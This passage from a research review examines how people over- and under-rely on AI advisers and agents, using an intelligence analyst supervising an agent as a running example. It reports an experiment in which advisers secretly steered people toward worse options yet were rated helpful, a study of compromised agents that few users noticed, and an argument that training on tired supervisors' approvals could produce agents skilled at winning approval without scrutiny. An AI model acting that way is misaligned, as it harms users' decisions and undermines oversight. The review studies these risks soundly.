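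Only 8.6% of participants (about 26 people) noticed that anything was wrong, and 2.7% (about eight) correctly identified the problem. Yet 75.3% had said they were confident they could recognise the risks of AI. Technical experts were often more vulnerable than other participants. Li and colleagues suggest that the experts' knowledge led them to focus on whether the agent was following a sound process, so they paid less attention to its output. People who were generally sceptical and liked to judge things for themselves noticed problems more often.

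These figures don't measure how often people overlook an agent's ordinary mistakes, which aren't designed to escape notice. Trusting the agent may also have been reasonable, since most people who use one at work have never encountered a compromised one. But in intelligence work, an adversary has reason to try to deceive an analyst's tools as well as the analyst. If an agent reads the radio intercepts and the analyst reads only its summary, the analyst may lose the chance to notice that a message looks planted.

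Security warnings often made participants trust the agent more, perhaps because the warnings made it seem open about its limits. According to Li and colleagues, a warning works better if it interrupts the task and makes the problem easy to check.

People may also be satisfied with an agent that has harmed their decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. The researchers designed one option in each decision to be the best, but some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse one. People's preferences moved towards the worse options, yet most still called these advisers helpful. Unlike in the farming trial, the best option was known, so the change was clearly a loss. An agency that judged its agents by asking analysts whether they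 were useful could miss this kind of failure.

### Does the design of agents weaken oversight?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers have designed agents in ways that make it unrealistic to address these risks as most people would, by asking the user to supervise the agent more carefully. Their position paper draws on other people's research and has no experiment of its own.

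They start from the premise that nobody can test an agent for every situation beforehand, because its purpose is to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions. Checking only the finished product also misses errors, so someone has to supervise the agent while it works. This person must pursue their own goal, keep track of the agent's plan, judge each action as an expert would and foresee its consequences. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. It also keeps asking for permission, and people who get many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. The analyst watching the convoy might approve 30 database searches without noticing that they all covered the same six hours.

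Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who stop doing a task themselves lose, over time, the skills they need to supervise it, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate agents, and tired supervisors tend to approve plans that are confident and easy to skim. Training on those approvals could unintentionally produce agents that are even better at getting approval without scrutiny.

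The farming trial supports part of this argument. Participants let 39% of the decisions pass without taking a position or asking about alternatives, even though they were trained in the methods and had only one analysis to supervise. But the session lasted about an hour, so gradual loss of skill can't explain the result. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility, and the trial didn't test it. The lower rate of serious flaws also complicates their case, because a person who supervises an agent imperfectly may still produce better work than one who works alone.

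They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while following a plan with many steps. This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Officers already supervise subordinates without being able to follow everything they do, partly by learning which kinds of work need checking.

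Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that better explanations and more detailed records would be enough, because an overloaded person won't read them. They would rather developers and employers change the work itself. An agent could ask for the user's opinion before giving its own, or present a completed block of work for review instead of requesting permission at every step. An employer could give supervisors breaks and make sure that whoever approves an agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it. They acknowledge that users may dislike some systems that reduce overreliance.

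### When delegation makes sense

Checking every choice an agent makes would remove most of the benefit of using it. A check is worthwhile when the chance that it will change the decision, multiplied by how much better the new decision would be, outweighs the time it takes. An analyst should therefore look first at choices that could reverse the recommendation. Suppose a strike requires a 90% probability that a convoy is hostile, and the agent estimates 95% using six hours of radio traffic. The choice of period doesn't affect the decision if using six days of traffic would lower the estimate to 93%, but it reverses the recommendation if the estimate would fall to 60%.

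People with more expertise seem better at deciding what to check. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used an agent to complete a data-science hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work. Counting completed tasks can therefore make careless delegation look productive. The sample was small and participants weren't randomly assigned to delegate more or less, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from delegation itself.

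Expertise also helped in Anthropic's much larger set of real sessions. Anthropic measured how often sessions achieved their goal with hard evidence of success, such as code that passed its tests. Novices met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. Most of the improvement came from reaching the intermediate level, so a supervisor may not need to be a leading expert. However, code can pass its tests even when the analyst has chosen the wrong thing to measure.

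Experience and education may affect how well people work with AI agents in different ways. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports a randomized experiment in which 976 managers worked on business strategy with a system of several AI agents, with GPT-4o (a language model released in 2024), or without AI. Experienced managers produced better work with the agents and did not become overconfident. Highly educated managers became more confident, but their work didn't improve. An agency that used degrees to choose who supervises AI agents could therefore pick people who are more confident in the result but no better at judging it.

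*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, by Ai2, a research institute that develops AI for science, is based on interviews with 17 scientists about what they want to verify when they delegate research. For example, someone who hands over a literature review needs to check whether the agent overlooked conflicting evidence, while someone who hands over data analysis needs to know which methods and files it used and whether the results can be reproduced. An analyst whose agent summarises intercepted calls could make similar checks, starting with which calls it left out.

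An agent can also speed up some of this checking. The four analytical decisions in the farming trial allow 16 combinations. Running all of them, which statisticians call a *multiverse analysis*, would take a person days but an agent perhaps minutes. If 15 of the 16 combinations favoured extending the advisory service, the board could mostly ignore the choice of method. If only eight did, the analyst would have to tell the board which choices made the difference and ask what it wanted the service to achieve. The analyst would still have to recognise that these four choices existed, because an agent that never mentions a choice will probably not vary it either.

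## Why do people accept or reject the advice, and what improves their choices?

An analyst who knows how to check an agent's work may still not do it because they trust the agent, are short of time, or expect less blame for following its advice. Others ignore good advice because they are sure of their own judgment or have seen the agent make a mistake. Each cause suggests a remedy, and researchers have tested most of these remedies.

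A remedy that makes people reject more wrong advice can still make their decisions worse if it also makes them reject more correct advice. Take the analyst in the earlier example who always switches to the agent's label and gets 80 of 100 convoys right. A warning that made this analyst reject a random half of the labels they disagreed with would cut the wrong labels they switch to from 14 to 7 and the correct ones from 24 to 12, so they would get only 75 convoys right. A good remedy has to reduce overreliance or underreliance without doing as much harm in the other direction.

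### Confidence and expectations

In the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people answered with a slider that ran from "definitely" one answer to "definitely" the other. They then saw advice and could move the slider again. The researchers explain the results with an *activation-integration model*. In the activation stage, a person decides whether to use the advice at all, which the researchers recorded as moving the slider by at least 3.5% of its length. In the integration stage, the person decides how far to move. The average effect of the advice is therefore

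share of cases in which people use the advice × average movement when they use it.

If people use advice half the time and move 40% of the way towards it when they do, they move 20% of the way on average.

Whether people use advice and how much they then change their answers depend on partly different things. When participants judged which period a painting came from, those who thought the advice came from an AI used it in 52% of cases, compared with 46% for those who thought it came from people. But among the answers that changed, the size of the change didn't differ detectably between the two groups. The other three tasks gave the same result. People who expected their adviser to be good at the task were more likely to use its advice, but didn't change their answers more when they did. People who were more confident in their own answers used advice less often and changed their answers less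 when they used it.

Experience seemed to affect only the first stage, deciding whether to use the advice at all. Among 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy skin lesions, those with about nine more years of practice had 57% lower odds of using the advice, but experience had no clear effect on how far they moved toward it. The dermatologists were right about 68% of the time on their own and the advice was right 83% of the time, so ignoring it probably made some of them less accurate. How much accuracy the most experienced lost depends on whether they were also better at the task.

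Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar effect of confidence in 27 students who solved visual puzzles. When the AI disagreed with them, students with the lowest confidence adopted its answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those with the highest. Relying on confidence in this way is sensible if people are confident mainly when they are right. But in the lie-detection experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues, participants with the best adviser were about 60% confident in their own guesses and right only 37% of the time. People who overrate themselves this much will reject good advice even if they judge the adviser correctly.

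### Telling people how accurate the AI is

If people decide whether to use advice partly from what they expect of the adviser, telling them how good the adviser is might improve their choices. Bhattacharya and colleagues told a random half of their participants how good the AI was. The table shows the share of all transcripts on which people switched to the AI's guess, and how much their accuracy changed as a result.

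| Adviser's accuracy | Switched, accuracy not disclosed | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in accuracy, not disclosed | Change in accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | About +10 points | About +10 points |

Without disclosure, participants followed all three advisers about equally often. They expected an AI to get about three of the five transcripts right, but only the best adviser did. Disclosure made participants follow the two weaker advisers less, and the weakest one's advice no longer made them less accurate.

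The benefit is less certain than it appears in the table. Among people with the weakest adviser, final accuracy was about the same for those who knew its record (25% correct) and those who didn't (26%). Those who didn't know the record had started with more correct guesses, about 31% compared with 25%, so their accuracy could fall further.

Disclosing the adviser's accuracy reduced overreliance on advisers that were worse than people expected, but it didn't reduce underreliance on the good one, which was right 60% of the time. Participants with that adviser got only 46% to 48% of their answers right, though they could have got 60% by copying it every time. They already expected it to be about that accurate and wrongly thought they were just as accurate themselves. Telling people their own past accuracy as well as the AI's might therefore help more, though this experiment didn't test that.

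An overall accuracy figure could also distract people from how an adviser's confidence varies between cases. Vodrahalli and colleagues described the same advice about paintings to different groups as 65%, 80% or 95% accurate. People in the 65% and 80% groups were more likely to use a recommendation when the adviser seemed surer of it, but the adviser's apparent confidence had no significant effect in the 95% group. The researchers suggest that people who thought the advice was nearly always right paid less attention to the adviser's confidence. An analyst told that an agent is 95% accurate might similarly overlook a label that the agent has marked as doubtful.

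### Checking takes effort

People may also accept advice because checking it seems like too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often choose to overrely on AI. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked, and tends to pick the option with the best balance of effort and reward. If this is right, an explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch.

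The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI named one exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no detectable difference. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

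When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong answers as those who saw no explanation, presumably because tracing the words through the maze was nearly as tedious as solving it. For the explanation that was easiest to use, the researchers coloured the part of the route beyond the wall blue. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

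People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent, as the cost-benefit account predicts. If an AI is wrong about one maze in five, a check that always finds the right answer earns an extra 10 cents per maze on average at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. The studies generally paid $4 for 20 minutes, and at that rate 10 cents is worth 30 seconds of someone's time and 0.2 cents is worth less than a second. In most of the experiments on explanations, participants earned only a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to check.

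Making advice easier to check therefore seems to reduce overreliance. The gain in accuracy on the largest mazes suggests that people weren't just rejecting more advice, right or wrong, although the researchers didn't focus on how often people rejected correct advice. The mazes were also an unusually favourable test, because every mistake showed up in the explanation as a highlighted line running through a wall. When an agent mislabels a convoy, the reasons it gives may still look sound.

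### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) describe a more worrying way to save effort, which is to adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They call this *cognitive surrender* and distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand over part of a task, for example to a calculator, but keep reasoning about it themselves.

Across three experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification.

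In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when it was set to answer correctly and 32% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They opened it for just over half of the puzzles, and then followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were more confident than people working alone (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

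The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Some people who "followed" it would have made the same mistake anyway, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Nobody recorded people's initial answers, so we can't tell how many. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. It is also unclear how careless people were, since anyone who had seen a chatbot do well at arithmetic had good reason to expect a correct answer. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

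Their second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under time pressure, regular users of the chatbot solved 71% of puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. The time limit had no clear effect on how well people told its correct answers from its wrong ones. An agent can therefore help a hurried analyst avoid some mistakes, but the analyst's accuracy then depends heavily on the agent's.

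### Feedback and visible mistakes

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without these rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92% compared with 88%). Few other remedies have reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

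The experiment can't show whether the pay or the feedback made the difference. Participants who got both were also much better at the puzzles without the chatbot, solving 64% instead of 42%. They probably rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers partly because they had worked out the right one, not only because they had become warier of the chatbot. They still accepted most of its wrong answers.

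In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. They called this *algorithm aversion*. People seemed to forgive a human's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's, so they gave up the better forecaster. This finding gave reason to expect that feedback would make people less willing to take an algorithm's advice.

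Shaw and Nave's participants didn't react this way when they opened the chatbot, though these figures wouldn't reflect anyone who stopped opening it after a mistake. One possible reason is that Dietvorst's participants had to choose between relying on the algorithm's forecasts and relying on a human's, while the chatbot's users could decide puzzle by puzzle and read its reasoning. People who can reject a single answer have less need to reject the whole system. The forecasters in Abeliuk's study could also decide case by case, and they trusted their statistical model less after it had done poorly but didn't abandon it.

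Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. This mainly reduces underreliance, since people use an algorithm they would otherwise refuse. A small adjustment does little to protect them from a bad forecast. If a forecast is 30 points too high and a person can lower it by only five, it will still be 25 points too high.

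This remedy also suits some decisions better than others. An analyst can't slightly adjust the label "hostile". They could lower an agent's estimate that a target is hostile from 92% to 88%, but if a strike requires at least 90%, that small adjustment reverses the decision.

People who never find out about an AI's mistakes may instead trust it too much. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. The researchers had deleted an important step from each of the AI's plans. In their second experiment, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive the advice or not. Receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. Those who chose to get or use the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step.

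An analyst who receives a thorough-looking assessment could similarly become more confident in it without noticing that it leaves out the possibility that the trucks belong to a farm. Agencies often can't give analysts feedback on live cases, because nobody learns the outcome. But they could mix in old cases with known answers and then show analysts where the agent went wrong.

### Answering first

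Shaw recommends that people who want to protect their skills or critical thinking form their own answer before they consult an AI (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*). Shaw and Nave didn't test this advice, but Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) did in an earlier experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They studied three *cognitive forcing functions*, which are design features meant to make people think before they accept a recommendation. One made people answer first, another made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and the third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

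The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The table shows how often participants did so. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two rows.

| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | AI with a forcing function |
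|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right | About 40% | About 72% | About 67% |

The forcing functions helped people resist wrong suggestions, but people also seem to have used correct ones less, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise describe these designs as reducing reliance on both correct and wrong advice. On this evidence, forcing functions mostly make people rely less on advice in general. That could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation is much worse than rejecting a correct one, as it may be when an agent recommends a strike.

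When the AI was wrong about a meal, people with a forcing function still did much worse than people who had no AI. The researchers found no significant differences between the three designs, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than a short delay. Most of the experiments described in earlier sections already required a first answer. The students in the drone experiment answered before the robot spoke, and they still reversed 58% of their identifications when it disagreed.

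These designs take more time, and users like them less. A 30-second wait on each of 200 alerts adds up to 100 minutes, and an analyst who must answer first has to examine every case, including the many that the agent would get right. Participants found the forcing functions more complex than designs that showed the suggestion at once. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most from the forcing functions, but they also liked them less than the simpler designs. An agency that chose software based on analysts' preferences might therefore reject the version that best protected against the agent's mistakes.

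Forcing functions don't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most effective designs for the few decisions where they are likely to change the outcome. For example, an agent could ask for the analyst's opinion first only when it is about to recommend a strike.

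### Who gets the blame

So far, the stakes have been effort and small payments, but a professional also has to consider who will be held responsible for a mistake. In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended the standard treatment, people held the doctor less liable for accepting that advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting it and giving the standard one did not similarly reduce how liable people held the doctor.

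If professionals expect to be judged like this, they have a personal reason to follow advice they doubt. Suppose an analyst expects five times as much blame for wrongly overruling the agent as for wrongly following it. By the cost threshold, an analyst who cared only about blame would follow the agent whenever its chance of being right exceeded 1/(1 + 5), or 17%, even if they thought its label was probably wrong. If they instead expected five times as much blame for wrongly following the agent, they would follow it only if they were at least 83% sure it was right. Neither threshold reflects the harm that a false or missed strike would cause.

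Holding people accountable for accuracy can work better. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a 2000 experiment, *Accountability and automation bias*, with a simulated flight like the one in their earlier work. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. This suggests that they overrelied on the automated aid less, but these errors don't measure whether they also rejected more correct instructions. The aid was also much simpler than today's agents, and the students could check it against gauges they knew were reliable.

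An analyst often has no such gauge, so a supervisor may have to ask for reasons. But in the farming trial, most participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when they justified their choices. A supervisor who only asks why the convoy seems hostile may just hear the agent's arguments repeated. Asking what the analyst thought before seeing the label, and which evidence they checked themselves, would reveal more.

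### When explanations help and when they only persuade

Explanations seem to make advice easier to check without slowing people down or threatening them with blame. Cohen and colleagues found that the same kind of explanation can help with one task and not with another. In their first experiment, the students who solved visual puzzles answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

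A second experiment gave 100 students different kinds of support with similar puzzles. The AI answered six of the ten puzzles correctly. Its answers raised students' accuracy from 25% to between 54% and 61%, but no additional support changed accuracy significantly. Students who read an explanation written by the AI corrected 16% of its mistakes. Those who saw the probability it gave to each possible answer corrected 38%, though the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

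The results were very different when 80 students answered verbal reasoning questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was again right about 60% of the questions.

| What students saw | Accepted the AI's correct answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
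| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |

Here the AI's explanations reduced both overreliance and underreliance, and students who read them did better than the AI. Even an argument for a wrong answer could help students find the right one, because it set out its steps and they could compare each step with the question. To check a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle, however, they had to translate the words back into shapes and positions, much as people in the maze task had to trace written directions through the maze.

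The type of task may not be the only reason for the contrast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the visual puzzles, while ChatGPT-5, a later model, explained the verbal questions. Claude sometimes had trouble counting the shapes, so its explanations may have been worse. The probabilities were also less useful for the verbal questions because the AI often gave high probabilities to its wrong answers. Each group had only 20 students. Newer models will write better explanations, but their explanations of wrong answers may also be more convincing.

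Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the final answers in the visual task would have been if a simple rule had chosen between the AI's answer and the student's. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI rated it much more probable than its second choice, and otherwise kept the student's. Accuracy would have been 70%, compared with 61% for students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The whole gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers (95% instead of 76%). The rule corrected slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes than the students did (31% instead of 38%), so it reduced underreliance but not overreliance. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment and tested it on answers they had already collected, so these results may overstate how well it works.

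Other research fits the idea that explanations help when people can test them against something other than the AI's word. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier work in which explanations made people trust correct and incorrect suggestions alike. Showing sources worked better, because people relied more on correct suggestions and accepted fewer wrong ones. Extra information that people can't test is less useful. In Connect Four, for example, probabilities didn't improve players' choices. The imagery analysts, however, made fewer counting errors with a table of six models, possibly because they could see how much the models disagreed.

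An agent that labels a convoy "hostile" could help the analyst check that label by circling the object it took for a rifle, linking to the 20 seconds of radio traffic that mentioned an ambush, and listing the calls it hadn't translated. The analyst could then play the recording and look at the object, perhaps discovering that it is a pole used to harvest olives. A fluent paragraph about suspicious movements and known militia routes would be less useful, because it might make the analyst more confident without giving them anything to check.

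## What do the laboratory tasks capture, and what do they miss?

Students who read an AI's explanations of law-school admission questions answered more of the questions correctly than the AI did. The explanations probably caused the improvement, because students were randomly assigned to groups, though each group had only 20 students. Whether explanations would help an analyst who is watching a convoy is a separate question. Psychologists call a study's ability to show cause and effect within its own task *internal validity*, and the extent to which the effect holds elsewhere *external validity*. A study can be strong on one and weak on the other. For instance, the comparison of West Point cadets with the public involved future officers but couldn't show why they differed from the public.

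Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley in the 1940s and 1950s, argued that researchers who want to generalise to a setting should sample its situations as carefully as they sample people. He called this *representative design*. In a study published in 1944, an experimenter stopped a student at irregular moments over several weeks of ordinary life and asked the student to estimate the size of whatever object they were looking at. The estimates therefore covered the kinds of objects and distances that people encounter.

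By Brunswik's standard, a laboratory version of the convoy decision would show real convoys, each kind as often as it appears on the road, with an agent that makes its usual mistakes. Many experimenters instead decide at random when the advice will be wrong. In real work, an agent is more likely to misjudge a dim or cluttered image, which the analyst will probably find hard too. In the aircraft and drone experiments, the advice was as likely to be wrong on an easy image as on a hard one, so participants probably had a better chance of catching mistakes than they would have with a real system.

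### Small payments and real stakes

In most of these experiments, a wrong answer costs the participant a few cents or nothing. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), which examines how researchers pay participants, warns that the money can motivate people more than the imagined consequences of the decision. It also notes that some published studies don't describe any payment scheme. Researchers can't ethically put lives at risk in an experiment, but several have varied the penalty for a mistake.

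*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text and an AI model that nearly always got them wrong. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among participants who could consult the AI, those with money at stake asked for its answer to 4.5 of the six questions on average and got 16% right, while those with nothing at stake asked for 5.3 and got 11% right. People without the AI got 27% or 28% right, with or without money at stake.

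In other experiments, higher stakes made people slower but no more accurate. Introzzi, in *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, had participants judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, then see an artificial adviser's answer and decide again. They could gain €1 or lose €0.50 on some trials, and gain €20 or lose €10 on others. In the first experiment, 44 participants took 4.3 seconds to make the final decision when the stakes were high and 3.6 seconds when they were low. At both levels, they moved their answers about 41% of the way towards the advice and were right about half the time. In a second experiment, with 55 people, higher stakes again slowed decisions, with no significant change in accuracy.

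The twentyfold difference in stakes involved little money per trial. Introzzi paid participants their average result on the high-stakes trials plus their average result on the low-stakes ones. In the second experiment, each participant had 78 high-stakes trials, so getting one right instead of wrong was worth €30/78, or about 38 cents. A €25 cap on total pay could reduce this further.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found that higher stakes made people rely more on wrong advice. The 52 participants diagnosed an invented disease in virtual creatures made of blocks, with help from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Some were told that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. Others were told that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, but only with higher accuracy. The second group took longer and accepted more wrong advice. Participants who copied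 the AI every time would have been right in 70% of cases, too few to earn any bonus under the rules they had been given.

The raised stakes may not have felt higher, because both groups typically rated the task's importance 5 out of 5. The measure of overreliance also included mistakes that people would have made without the AI. A measure that excluded those mistakes showed a difference in the same direction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

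In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI that was wrong half the time. Participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer and, on some reviews, lost 80 cents for each wrong one. With this penalty, they were slightly less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong, both when they saw no explanation and when they read one written by a chatbot. When only answers given within 30 seconds earned money, participants rushed more than they had to, taking about 20 seconds, compared with 30 when there was no limit. Under this limit, those who read the chatbot's explanations became significantly worse at using the advice.

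These results make sense if higher stakes lead people to try harder, but extra effort helps only when they have a useful way to apply it. People who had seen a film could search their memory instead of asking the AI. People who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one gain little from rereading it, and pressure may push them towards the AI's advice. When the video can settle the matter, laboratory participants therefore probably accept more wrong advice than an analyst would, because they have only small payments at stake. When the analyst has no way to check, higher stakes could leave reliance on the AI unchanged or increase it. None of these experiments reproduces the fear of killing someone or of facing an inquiry afterwards.

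### When the agent is almost always right

Experimenters give participants a lot of wrong advice so that they can study how people respond to it. Even a fairly reliable aid by the standards of this research, the automated one in Skitka's simulated cockpit, failed on 12 of 100 events. An agency would probably not keep an agent that was wrong half the time. The table compares such an agent with one that is wrong in 1% of cases. The last row assumes an analyst who is right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent of the agent's.

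| | Advice wrong half the time | Advice wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors in 10 trials | 5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of seeing no errors in 40 trials | Almost none | 67% |
| Trials needed to expect 12 errors | 24 | 1,200 |
| Chance that the agent is right when the analyst disagrees | 30% | 98% |

Suppose an analyst receives 200 recommendations a day from the more reliable agent, and about two are wrong. Checking every recommendation for five minutes would take almost 17 hours. Checking only the 61 or so that the analyst disagrees with would still take about five hours and catch only one or two of the agent's errors, and the analyst would first have to form an opinion on all 200. Checking 20 at random would take an hour and 40 minutes and find one error every five days on average.

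An analyst in this position will accept most recommendations unchecked, and usually should. This makes it hard to stay alert for the few that need checking. In a 2005 visual search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed about 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the same happens with AI advice, people who are used to a reliable agent will overlook a larger share of its mistakes than laboratory participants do.

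Even if people accept a larger share of the wrong advice from an agent that is rarely wrong, they will still make fewer mistakes overall. If they accept 60% of the wrong advice from an agent that is wrong half the time, they follow wrong advice in 30 of 100 decisions. If they accept 90% of the wrong advice from an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, they do so in fewer than one. Experiments in which the agent is often wrong therefore probably exaggerate how often AI advice misleads people and underestimate how likely people are to accept any particular error. The underestimate matters more when a single error can kill many people.

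### Adversaries, missing answers and other people

When experimenters select wrong advice at random, they probably make human review look more protective than it would be against deception, because a real adversary has reason to create situations in which the agent and the analyst will both be wrong. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on deliberate attacks against AI models and found nine that dealt meaningfully with the people who use them. Their search relied partly on keywords and automated comparisons of abstracts, so it may have missed some.

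Most laboratory tasks also have a known answer and require participants to choose an answer. An analyst, by contrast, can report "unknown", which may be the most useful thing to tell a commander. Marcoccia and colleagues let people decline to answer, and found that they did so far less often when they had an AI. In the experiment with 10-cent stakes, people without the AI declined 41% of the questions, compared with 8% for those who could consult it. In another experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the figures were 39% and 7%. Experiments that force a choice between "hostile" and "harmless" can't detect this effect, so they miss one way an agent could make analysts too decisive.

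Experiments that give immediate feedback probably overestimate how quickly analysts would learn where the agent fails, because on the job analysts may wait months to learn an outcome or never learn it.

Laboratory participants nearly always decide alone, whereas a colleague or superior may review an analyst's judgment before anyone acts on it. If the reviewer examines the evidence independently, the final decision would be wrong less often than laboratory results suggest. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary catches far fewer errors. Berger and colleagues found that even a reviewer who hasn't seen the agent's answer may make the same mistake.

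Orders and procedures can make people rely on an agent more or less. People are less likely to act on an agent's word alone when a rule requires two independent sources before a strike, and more likely to follow the agent if they need a supervisor's permission to overrule it. Laboratory participants usually choose their own threshold for acting on a recommendation, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people act in an organisation that sets the threshold for them.

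### A child-welfare hotline and the courts

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a test of how professionals handle wrong advice in real work. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a statistical model gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to be removed from home, it marked the call for mandatory investigation, and staff could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that the system had been miscalculating some of the model's inputs.

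*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with those the model should have produced. It covered 11,802 cases from before and after the model was introduced. Once the model was in use, staff investigated 71% of the calls it should have marked as mandatory, up from 58%, which shows that they used the scores. But they investigated only 66% of the calls it did mark as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

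The staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated calls whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

These professionals didn't follow the model blindly, but they had advantages that many laboratory participants lack. They heard the call and could check the family's history in the county's records, which still had the correct values for information the faulty system had reported as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before they had the model. Most of the displayed scores were close to the corrected ones, which were themselves only predictions, so overriding a wrong score didn't guarantee the right decision.

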